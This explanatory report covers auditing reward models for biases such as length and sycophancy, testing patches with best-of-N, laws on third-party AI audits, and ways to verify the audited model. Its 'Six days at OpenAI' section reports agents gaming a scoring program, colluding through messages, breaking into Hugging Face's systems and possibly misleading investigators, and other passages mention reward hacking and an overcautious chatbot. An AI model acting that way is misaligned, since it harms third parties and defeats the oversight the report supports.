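1. Before seeing any results, write down which attributes to measure, how to measure quality, and which results would count as failure.
2. Repeat the original test on fresh prompts, preferably from two sources, such as one set labelled by people and one by an AI judge.
3. Compare the spread of the scores before and after the patch, since training depends on it.
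4. Run best-of-N with the original and the patched scores on responses from at least two reference models from different families.
5. In the selected responses, measure quality and several attributes that the patch did not target.
6. If possible, train a small policy on each version of the scores, with several random seeds, and measure the same things.
7. If quality falls, repeat the test with the patch at partial strength.

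Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. These attributes can be linked unexpectedly. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy. Refusals are also worth tracking, because another team that retested a length penalty found that the chatbot became overcautious.

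The measure of quality should be independent of the reward model, because an AI judge that uses the same criteria may make the same errors. Answer keys are the best measure where they exist.

#### Best-of-N as a test

For each prompt, the auditor samples 16 responses from a reference model, scores them with the original and patched reward models, and keeps the top-scoring response from each. Both reward models score the same 16 responses, so any difference between the selected responses comes from the patch. Comparing the selected responses with one picked at random from the same 16 shows whether selection improves quality at all.

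The standard estimate of how far this selection moves the responses from the reference model, in KL divergence, is

KL ≈ ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). If a response scores higher than a share u of the reference model's responses, best-of-N makes it N · u^(N−1) times as likely. The formula is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses. The estimate assumes that no two responses tie. It is the same for every reward model, so the original and patched versions are tested at the same KL divergence.

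The shift grows slowly, to 3.2 nats at N = 64 and 4.5 at N = 256. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 responses per prompt, so best-of-N can't reproduce the effect of heavy training. The overrated phrase in the earlier example appears in one response in 10,000 but in 69% of the ideal policy's answers. Best-of-16 would select it at most 0.16% of the time, because it would rarely be among the 16. Best-of-N also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so the procedure checks the spread of the scores separately and, where possible, trains a policy.

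#### Setting the thresholds

A patcher might decide in advance that the targeted bias must fall by at least half, that accuracy must not fall by more than 2 percentage points, and that no other attribute may drift by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Without such limits, a bad result is easy to explain away.

By default, Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as real only if it exceeds about two standard errors, which corresponds to a 5% significance level. This rule makes it easier for a patch to pass when the experiment is small and noisy. With the penalty of 4, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 4 points, but with only four seeds the change was too uncertain to count clearly as harm. A stricter rule would require the whole confidence interval to lie within the limit, so that a patch can't pass just because the experiment was too small to detect the harm.

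Detecting a small fall in accuracy takes many prompts. If a patch changes whether the selected answer is correct on 16% of prompts, Miller's formula gives about 500 independent prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall, and about 3,100 for a 2-point fall.

### What access each step needs

| Step | Least access to the reward model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original test | Query access, rankings suffice | Fresh prompts and rewrites |
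| Compare the spread of scores | Query access with numerical scores | Nothing |
| Best-of-N | Query access, rankings suffice | Two open chatbots to sample from |
| Measure quality and other attributes | None beyond best-of-N | Answer keys, people or an independent judge |
| Try partial strengths | Numerical scores for a score correction, weights for an edit to the model | The same responses as before |
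| Train a small policy | Numerical scores in bulk, in practice usually weights | A GPU and an open chatbot |
| Predict the effect on the developer's chatbot | Numerical scores | The developer's reference model, β and training settings |

Running best-of-16 on 500 prompts with two reference models takes 16,000 scores. If the patch is a length penalty, the auditor can calculate the patched scores from the originals without further queries. If the service returns only rankings, finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons per prompt, provided the rankings are consistent.

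Training a policy may take fewer scores and less computing power than one might expect. Judging by their settings, Lamparth and colleagues scored fewer than 10,000 responses per run, and each experiment fitted on a single GPU. An auditor could in principle buy that many scores from a service, although the traffic might trigger the service's defences against copying. The counselling run needed far more, about 102,000 scores (200 steps of 512 responses).

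An outsider can complete most of this list for an open reward model. For a closed one, the outsider usually lacks the developer's reference model, and the four-chatbot proof shows why that matters. A patch that passes with two open chatbots is more credible, but the developer's chatbot may combine length, confidence and accuracy differently. An auditor can therefore claim only that no substitution appeared among the attributes measured, with the chatbots tested.

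### The chatbot that is already trained

Patching a reward model doesn't change a chatbot already trained with it. The chatbot's learned behavior is stored in its own parameters, and it normally answers users without using the reward model. A developer can apply the patch to the chatbot's answers by retraining it with the patched reward model or by using the patched model's scores to select among its answers.

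Retraining is cleaner when it starts again from the reference model and repeats the reinforcement learning with the patched scores. Continuing from the current chatbot takes less work but may not remove an established habit, because GRPO compares each reply with others from the same group, and a penalty that applies equally to all of them cancels out. If 99% of a chatbot's replies begin with "Okay", all the replies in a group of 16 will do so 85% of the time, and the chatbot learns nothing from the penalty in those groups. In the counselling experiment, Dynalize's penalties made common exploits much rarer, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training.

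Selecting answers with the patched scores doesn't change the chatbot's parameters, so the developer can start or stop at any time. But it takes N times as much computation to produce each answer, and it can only choose among the answers the chatbot writes. If 95% of them flatter the user, all 16 candidates will be flattering 44% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would then have to pick a flattering answer.

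To find out whether a fix reached users, an outside auditor must test the chatbot again with the same prompts as before. Better answers wouldn't prove that the patch caused the improvement, because developers often change several things in one update. The comparison also requires answers from the old version, so the auditor should save them before the developer withdraws that version.

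## Getting access and getting a fix adopted

An outsider can audit a downloaded reward model without asking permission. Auditing one that a company keeps private requires the company's agreement or a law that compels it to cooperate. None of the laws and bills below appears to mention reward models by name. They regulate the released chatbot or the company's safety programme, so it's open to interpretation whether they cover the model that scored the chatbot's answers.

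### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and its timetable let the European Commission start enforcing them in August 2026. A reward model with a linear head would hardly count as a general-purpose model, because it outputs a number and can't write text. But the Act can still cover it as part of how a developer trained a chatbot. Providers must keep technical documentation that includes their training methods and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For a chatbot trained with RLHF, honest documentation has to describe the reward. The provider shows this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, but not to the public.

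Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The clause covers the general-purpose model. The Commission could argue that nobody can understand a chatbot's flattery without examining the reward model used to train it, and the developer could reply that the reward model is a separate system it never put on the market.

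The Act also requires a public "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The Commission's template for this summary covers every stage of training, including alignment, so it should cover preference data, but it asks only for the kinds and sources of data. A company could comply by reporting that it bought human feedback from contractors, and an auditor would still not know which answers the raters preferred.

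A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it agree to involve qualified external evaluators in testing the most capable models, with exceptions. But this part of the code concerns severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It does not cover a preference for long answers, and it would cover flattery only if it amounted to large-scale manipulation.

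### California and the states that followed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's design as trusting companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims.

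The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for reinforcement learning. It doesn't require the developer to disclose what the reinforcement learning rewarded. A reward model would rarely reach the threshold by itself. Pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, the base of several open reward models, took about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

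Another California law, AB 2013, comes closer to covering preference data. It requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system, including the types of labels. Whether this covers preference pairs may depend on the training method. With DPO, the developer trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, so the law should apply. With a separate reward model, the developer could argue that the pairs were used to train only the reward model, which is not a generative system.

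DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the audits are annual and that neither California's law nor New York's requires them. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

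The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. If the company promises in that framework to test for reward hacking before each release, the auditor has a reason to ask for the reward model. If the framework doesn't mention rewards, the auditor could give the company a clean report without learning that a reward model exists.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) describes measures elsewhere that prepare for audits without requiring them. In California, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. If the state reads "audit" broadly, this could apply to a university group that tests reward models and publishes its results. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to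 license auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that a proposal before the Massachusetts Senate would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Frequent checks would suit reward models because developers can retrain them between chatbot releases. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills, including this one, are converging on published safety frameworks. A framework for catastrophic risks is unlikely to cover how annotators chose between two answers.

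### The federal proposals

Congress has passed none of the federal proposals. The most developed one began as the Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development in return for binding federal audits of the largest developers. The freeze would have overridden AB 2013, one of the few rules that might cover preference data.

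Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The bill's requirements include independent audits, model cards, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the audit requirement (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

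Two rival proposals would give the government more direct control. The newsletter Transformer compared all three in "The strongest AI bills yet" (4 December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three, the SAFE AI Act seems the most likely to give evaluators access to a reward model, because evaluators inside a company could ask which scores guided training, while an official approving a finished model might see only the chatbot.

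| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Does it reach the reward model? | Does it reach the preference data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Arguably, through the Commission | A public summary of kinds and sources |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| California AB 2013 | In force | No | A public summary, arguably |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed | Only if the company's framework depends on it | Only if the company's framework depends on it |
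| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | No right of access | No right of access |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted, orders a study | No | No |
| Massachusetts proposal | Pending | Unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Unclear | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | Not law | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not law | Plausibly, through on-site evaluators | Plausibly, through on-site evaluators |

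### What researchers want disclosed

Researchers have asked for much more specific disclosure than legislators have. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed a "reward report" that records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal, who has a say in it, and how the designers check for unwanted effects. The designers update the report whenever they change the system. A reward report on GPT-4o would have recorded when and why OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal that preceded the flattery episode.

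*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) lists what developers who use RLHF should disclose. The list includes how the developer chose and trained the annotators, selected examples for them to compare, handled their disagreements, and tested the reward model. Most of this information can't be recovered from the weights, so it would be worth having even for an open reward model. Disclosing it would also take a developer little work, since somebody in the company must already have written the annotators' instructions.

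In Interconnects in 2023, Lambert argued for query access to reward models partly because he predicted that companies would move beyond stated preferences and reward whatever keeps people engaged. They would use signals such as whether a user closes the tab halfway through an answer or requests a new one. Documentation of preference pairs would not cover these signals, so a disclosure rule should include every source of reward and its weight in the total.

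A different approach is to let auditors see confidential material and publish only their conclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels that tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly draws conclusions about one system.
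- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and requires less trust in the company's statements. The audit also takes in risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 takes still less for granted. Brundage and colleagues consider it infeasible for now.
- AAL-4, also infeasible for now, would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They want auditors to have access that includes model internals, training processes and interviews with staff, in proportion to the audit's scope. That could easily include a reward model, though an auditor would have to ask for it. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when its assumptions stop holding. Retraining is the obvious trigger for a reward model.

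The levels would particularly help readers of a reward model audit. "We found no length bias" is stronger evidence if the auditor picked the prompts and confirmed which model produced the scores than if the company ran the queries and passed on the results.

### Developers' objections

Outsiders can meet some of the objections to access more easily than others.

**Trade secrets.** The mix of reward signals and the annotation guidelines may well give a company a competitive advantage. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" but warns that repeating a company's tests may expose methods or infrastructure the company can't safely share. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under contract. An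 auditor can also publish evidence of a reward model's bias without revealing the signal mix or the guidelines, because counterfactual pairs and their scores are enough to show the bias.

Sharing preference data can compromise the privacy of users and annotators, but many useful checks need only totals. For example, the auditor can write a program that counts how often the longer answer wins, and the company can run it on the data and return a single percentage. The company should withhold totals for very small groups, which could identify a person. The auditor also needs some assurance that the company ran the program on the real data.

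**Security.** *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, sorts the dangers of outside access into seven categories, from theft of the model to logins that keep working after the evaluation ends. Its safeguards include granting the least access that the task requires and setting a time limit. Theft of a reward model can be serious even though, unlike a chatbot, it can't write malware. If a company built it from its own best language model, a thief could remove the reward head, attach an output layer and recover much of that model. That risk is a strong reason not to hand out the weights, but it gives the company little reason to refuse queries or supervised work on its premises.

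A rival could copy the reward model by training its own on the scores, and a cap on queries may not prevent this. A contract with a named auditor is probably better protection.

**Gaming.** Publishing a reward model, or a list of its flaws, could help others exploit it. The chatbot in Anthropic's auditing game exploited new reward-model errors after reading about them, so a published list that ends up in training data could make matters worse. But the counselling chatbot found its exploits without a list. A short embargo while the developer fixes the flaw deals with most of this risk, provided it has an end date.

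Trade groups also objected that the audits required by the Illinois law were premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. For reward models, this objection is partly right. Methods for measuring length bias or the effect of expressed uncertainty exist, and anyone can repeat them on open models. But nobody has agreed how much bias is too much, so an auditor could measure a flaw accurately and still have no standard for failing the model.

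### Showing that the audited model is the one that was used

A company could let an auditor examine a clean reward model but train its chatbot with a different one. This could also happen by accident, since teams keep many versions. The auditor therefore has to check that the model under examination is a particular fixed file and that this file produced the scores used in training.

For the first check, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of the reward model's weights before training starts and lodges it with a third party. The hash is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the weights, so anyone who later holds the file can recompute the hash and compare. An ordinary server can hash an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 16 gigabytes, in well under a minute.

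The second check is harder, and how far an auditor can get depends on the form of access.

#### A research interface

The developer could open a scoring service to approved researchers. The computing needed is too small to be an obstacle. An 8-billion-parameter model would take about 11 minutes to produce the 16,000 scores needed for the best-of-N check described earlier, assuming 500 tokens per response and a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second. A 70-billion-parameter model would take about an hour and a half with the same computing power.

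The interface alone doesn't show which model is answering. To check, the developer could release a random sample of responses from the training logs with their recorded scores, and the auditor could resubmit the responses and compare the new scores. If 1% of the logged scores had come from another model, there would be only about a 5% chance that 300 sampled scores would all match, apart from small rounding differences. However, the test relies on the developer to draw the sample fairly and keep genuine logs.

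#### Supervised work on the premises

An auditor inside the company can choose the sample and interview the people who ran the training. With enough computing power, the auditor can also repeat part of the training. The developer saves the chatbot's state before each step, the auditor picks steps at random, and the two sides check whether rerunning them with the audited reward model gives the same result. If the developer had used a different reward model for a tenth of a 600-step run, checking 29 random steps would reveal it about 95% of the time, using about 5% of the computing power of the original run. GPUs don't always reproduce a calculation exactly, so the two sides have to agree on a tolerance first.

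#### Secure hardware

Some recent processors support attestation, which means they can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of exactly what they ran, including the model's hash. If the reward model ran this way during both training and the audit, matching hashes would show the auditor that it was the same file without revealing the weights. In a 2024 study of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that running in a sealed area slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all.

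This can't help with a chatbot that the developer has already trained, because nobody can produce the signed statements afterwards. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the building where the chip is kept. In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from some secure processors by attaching cheap equipment to the memory. Their attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server, which the developer has.

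#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the secret numbers used in it. The developer commits to the reward model's weights, computes a score and attaches a proof that the committed weights give that score for the given text. The auditor can check the proof without trusting the developer's hardware.

Proving a reward model's score is easier than proving a chatbot's answer, because a score takes a single pass through the network, while an answer is produced token by token. *zkLLM*, a 2024 paper by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, describes a method that could prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving 300 logged scores would take up to 75 hours on one GPU, which a company could easily afford. Proving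 3,000 would take up to 750 hours, or about a month. Larger models would take longer, and newer methods may be faster.

Proving that these scores shaped the chatbot is harder. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to network size, it would take about five years to prove the 600-step run of the 3-billion-parameter chatbot in the length-penalty experiment. This estimate is crude because the networks are very different, but commercial chatbots are far larger than either. For now, a company would do better to prove a random sample of scores and let an auditor rerun a random sample of training steps.

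### Six days at OpenAI

An outside investigation at OpenAI in 2026 gives an idea of the terms an auditor can expect. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the scoring program.

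An obvious question was whether the agents' training had rewarded this sort of cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR, the research group where Wijk and Cotra work, had just called for investigations into how the motives behind such incidents arise from training. But the agreement with OpenAI, reached on 29 July, limited the investigation to seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also redacted some context about how the main model was trained and used.

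The investigators couldn't query that model either, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't test counterfactual pairs as an auditor does, changing one detail of the situation to see whether the behaviour changed.

The investigators had planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI at first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out the limits of this sample, the company invited them back twice and eventually provided nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. The larger set changed their understanding. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. When a developer offers an auditor a selection of preference pairs, the auditor should likewise ask how the pairs were chosen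 or, better, ask for a random sample.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so even with six days, the three investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. They used about $400,000 in free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found mistakes in its analysis and said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* and limited it to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. The private version had more than 100. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that a report produced on these terms can't be called independent, partly because the company could refuse access next time. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies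 from inviting outsiders and that this affected some of their decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. As a safeguard, they secured the right to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. They stated that, except where noted, it had not.

The public therefore depends on OpenAI for an account of the training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) discusses reward hacking and changes to reinforcement learning, but the investigators' remit did not include checking it. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident didn't trigger the reporting duty in California's SB 53, which covers a narrow set of events such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that arise outside an evaluation. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law requiring checks on products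 at release would not have covered it.

Someone negotiating an audit of a reward model could ask for the model's hash, a random sample of the training logs, permission to query the model, and the right to publish confirmed examples of a flaw. The contract should include the question of what the training rewarded, because an auditor can't add it later without the company's consent.

### From a finding to a fix

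Software companies have long had procedures for receiving reports of security holes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar procedures for AI, including standard report forms, company programmes that accept more than security flaws, and a way to pass a report to every developer it affects. The last of these matters for reward models because many share a base model or training data. For example, a flaw in one of Skywork's models may affect companies that Skywork doesn't know about.

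A report on a reward model should let the developer reproduce the problem quickly. It should include the model's exact version, the prompts and counterfactual pairs, the scores, the usual spread of scores for comparison, and evidence that people dislike the attribute. If the outsider has tested a patch, the report should cover its side effects as well as its benefits, because a developer has good reason to ignore, for example, a length penalty whose effect on accuracy hasn't been tested.

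If the licence permits, an outsider can patch an open model without waiting for the developer by publishing an edited reward head as a small file. Anyone who uses the model can install the file or remove it. But people who downloaded the model earlier may never hear of the patch, and nobody can recall their copies.

With a closed model, researchers also risk losing their accounts or facing legal action if their tests break the terms of service. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would legally protect good-faith research and auditing as long as the auditor follows established good practice. The EU's code of practice contains a limited version, in which companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against external evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as following the company's disclosure policy. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees,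 so they may protect someone at the company who knows about a dangerous reward signal but not an academic who discovers it from outside.

No measure in force clearly obliges a developer to patch a reward model because an outsider found a flaw. The AI Act comes closest. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, and can restrict or withdraw the model. A flaw that rewards ordinary flattery or padding is unlikely to raise such concerns. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a developer that promised in its framework to fix confirmed reward flaws would have to do so, but few companies have an obvious reason to make that promise.

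Liability could create stronger pressure. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If it passed, a well-documented report that a developer had ignored might become evidence in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could remove the Illinois audit requirement.

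Until then, adoption depends mostly on persuasion and publicity. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o without a legal order, once users could see the problem. A subtle bias in a reward model won't cause that kind of outcry. A legal duty to fix such a bias would also have to cover the chatbot trained with the reward model, or a company could patch only the reward model and report the flaw as fixed.
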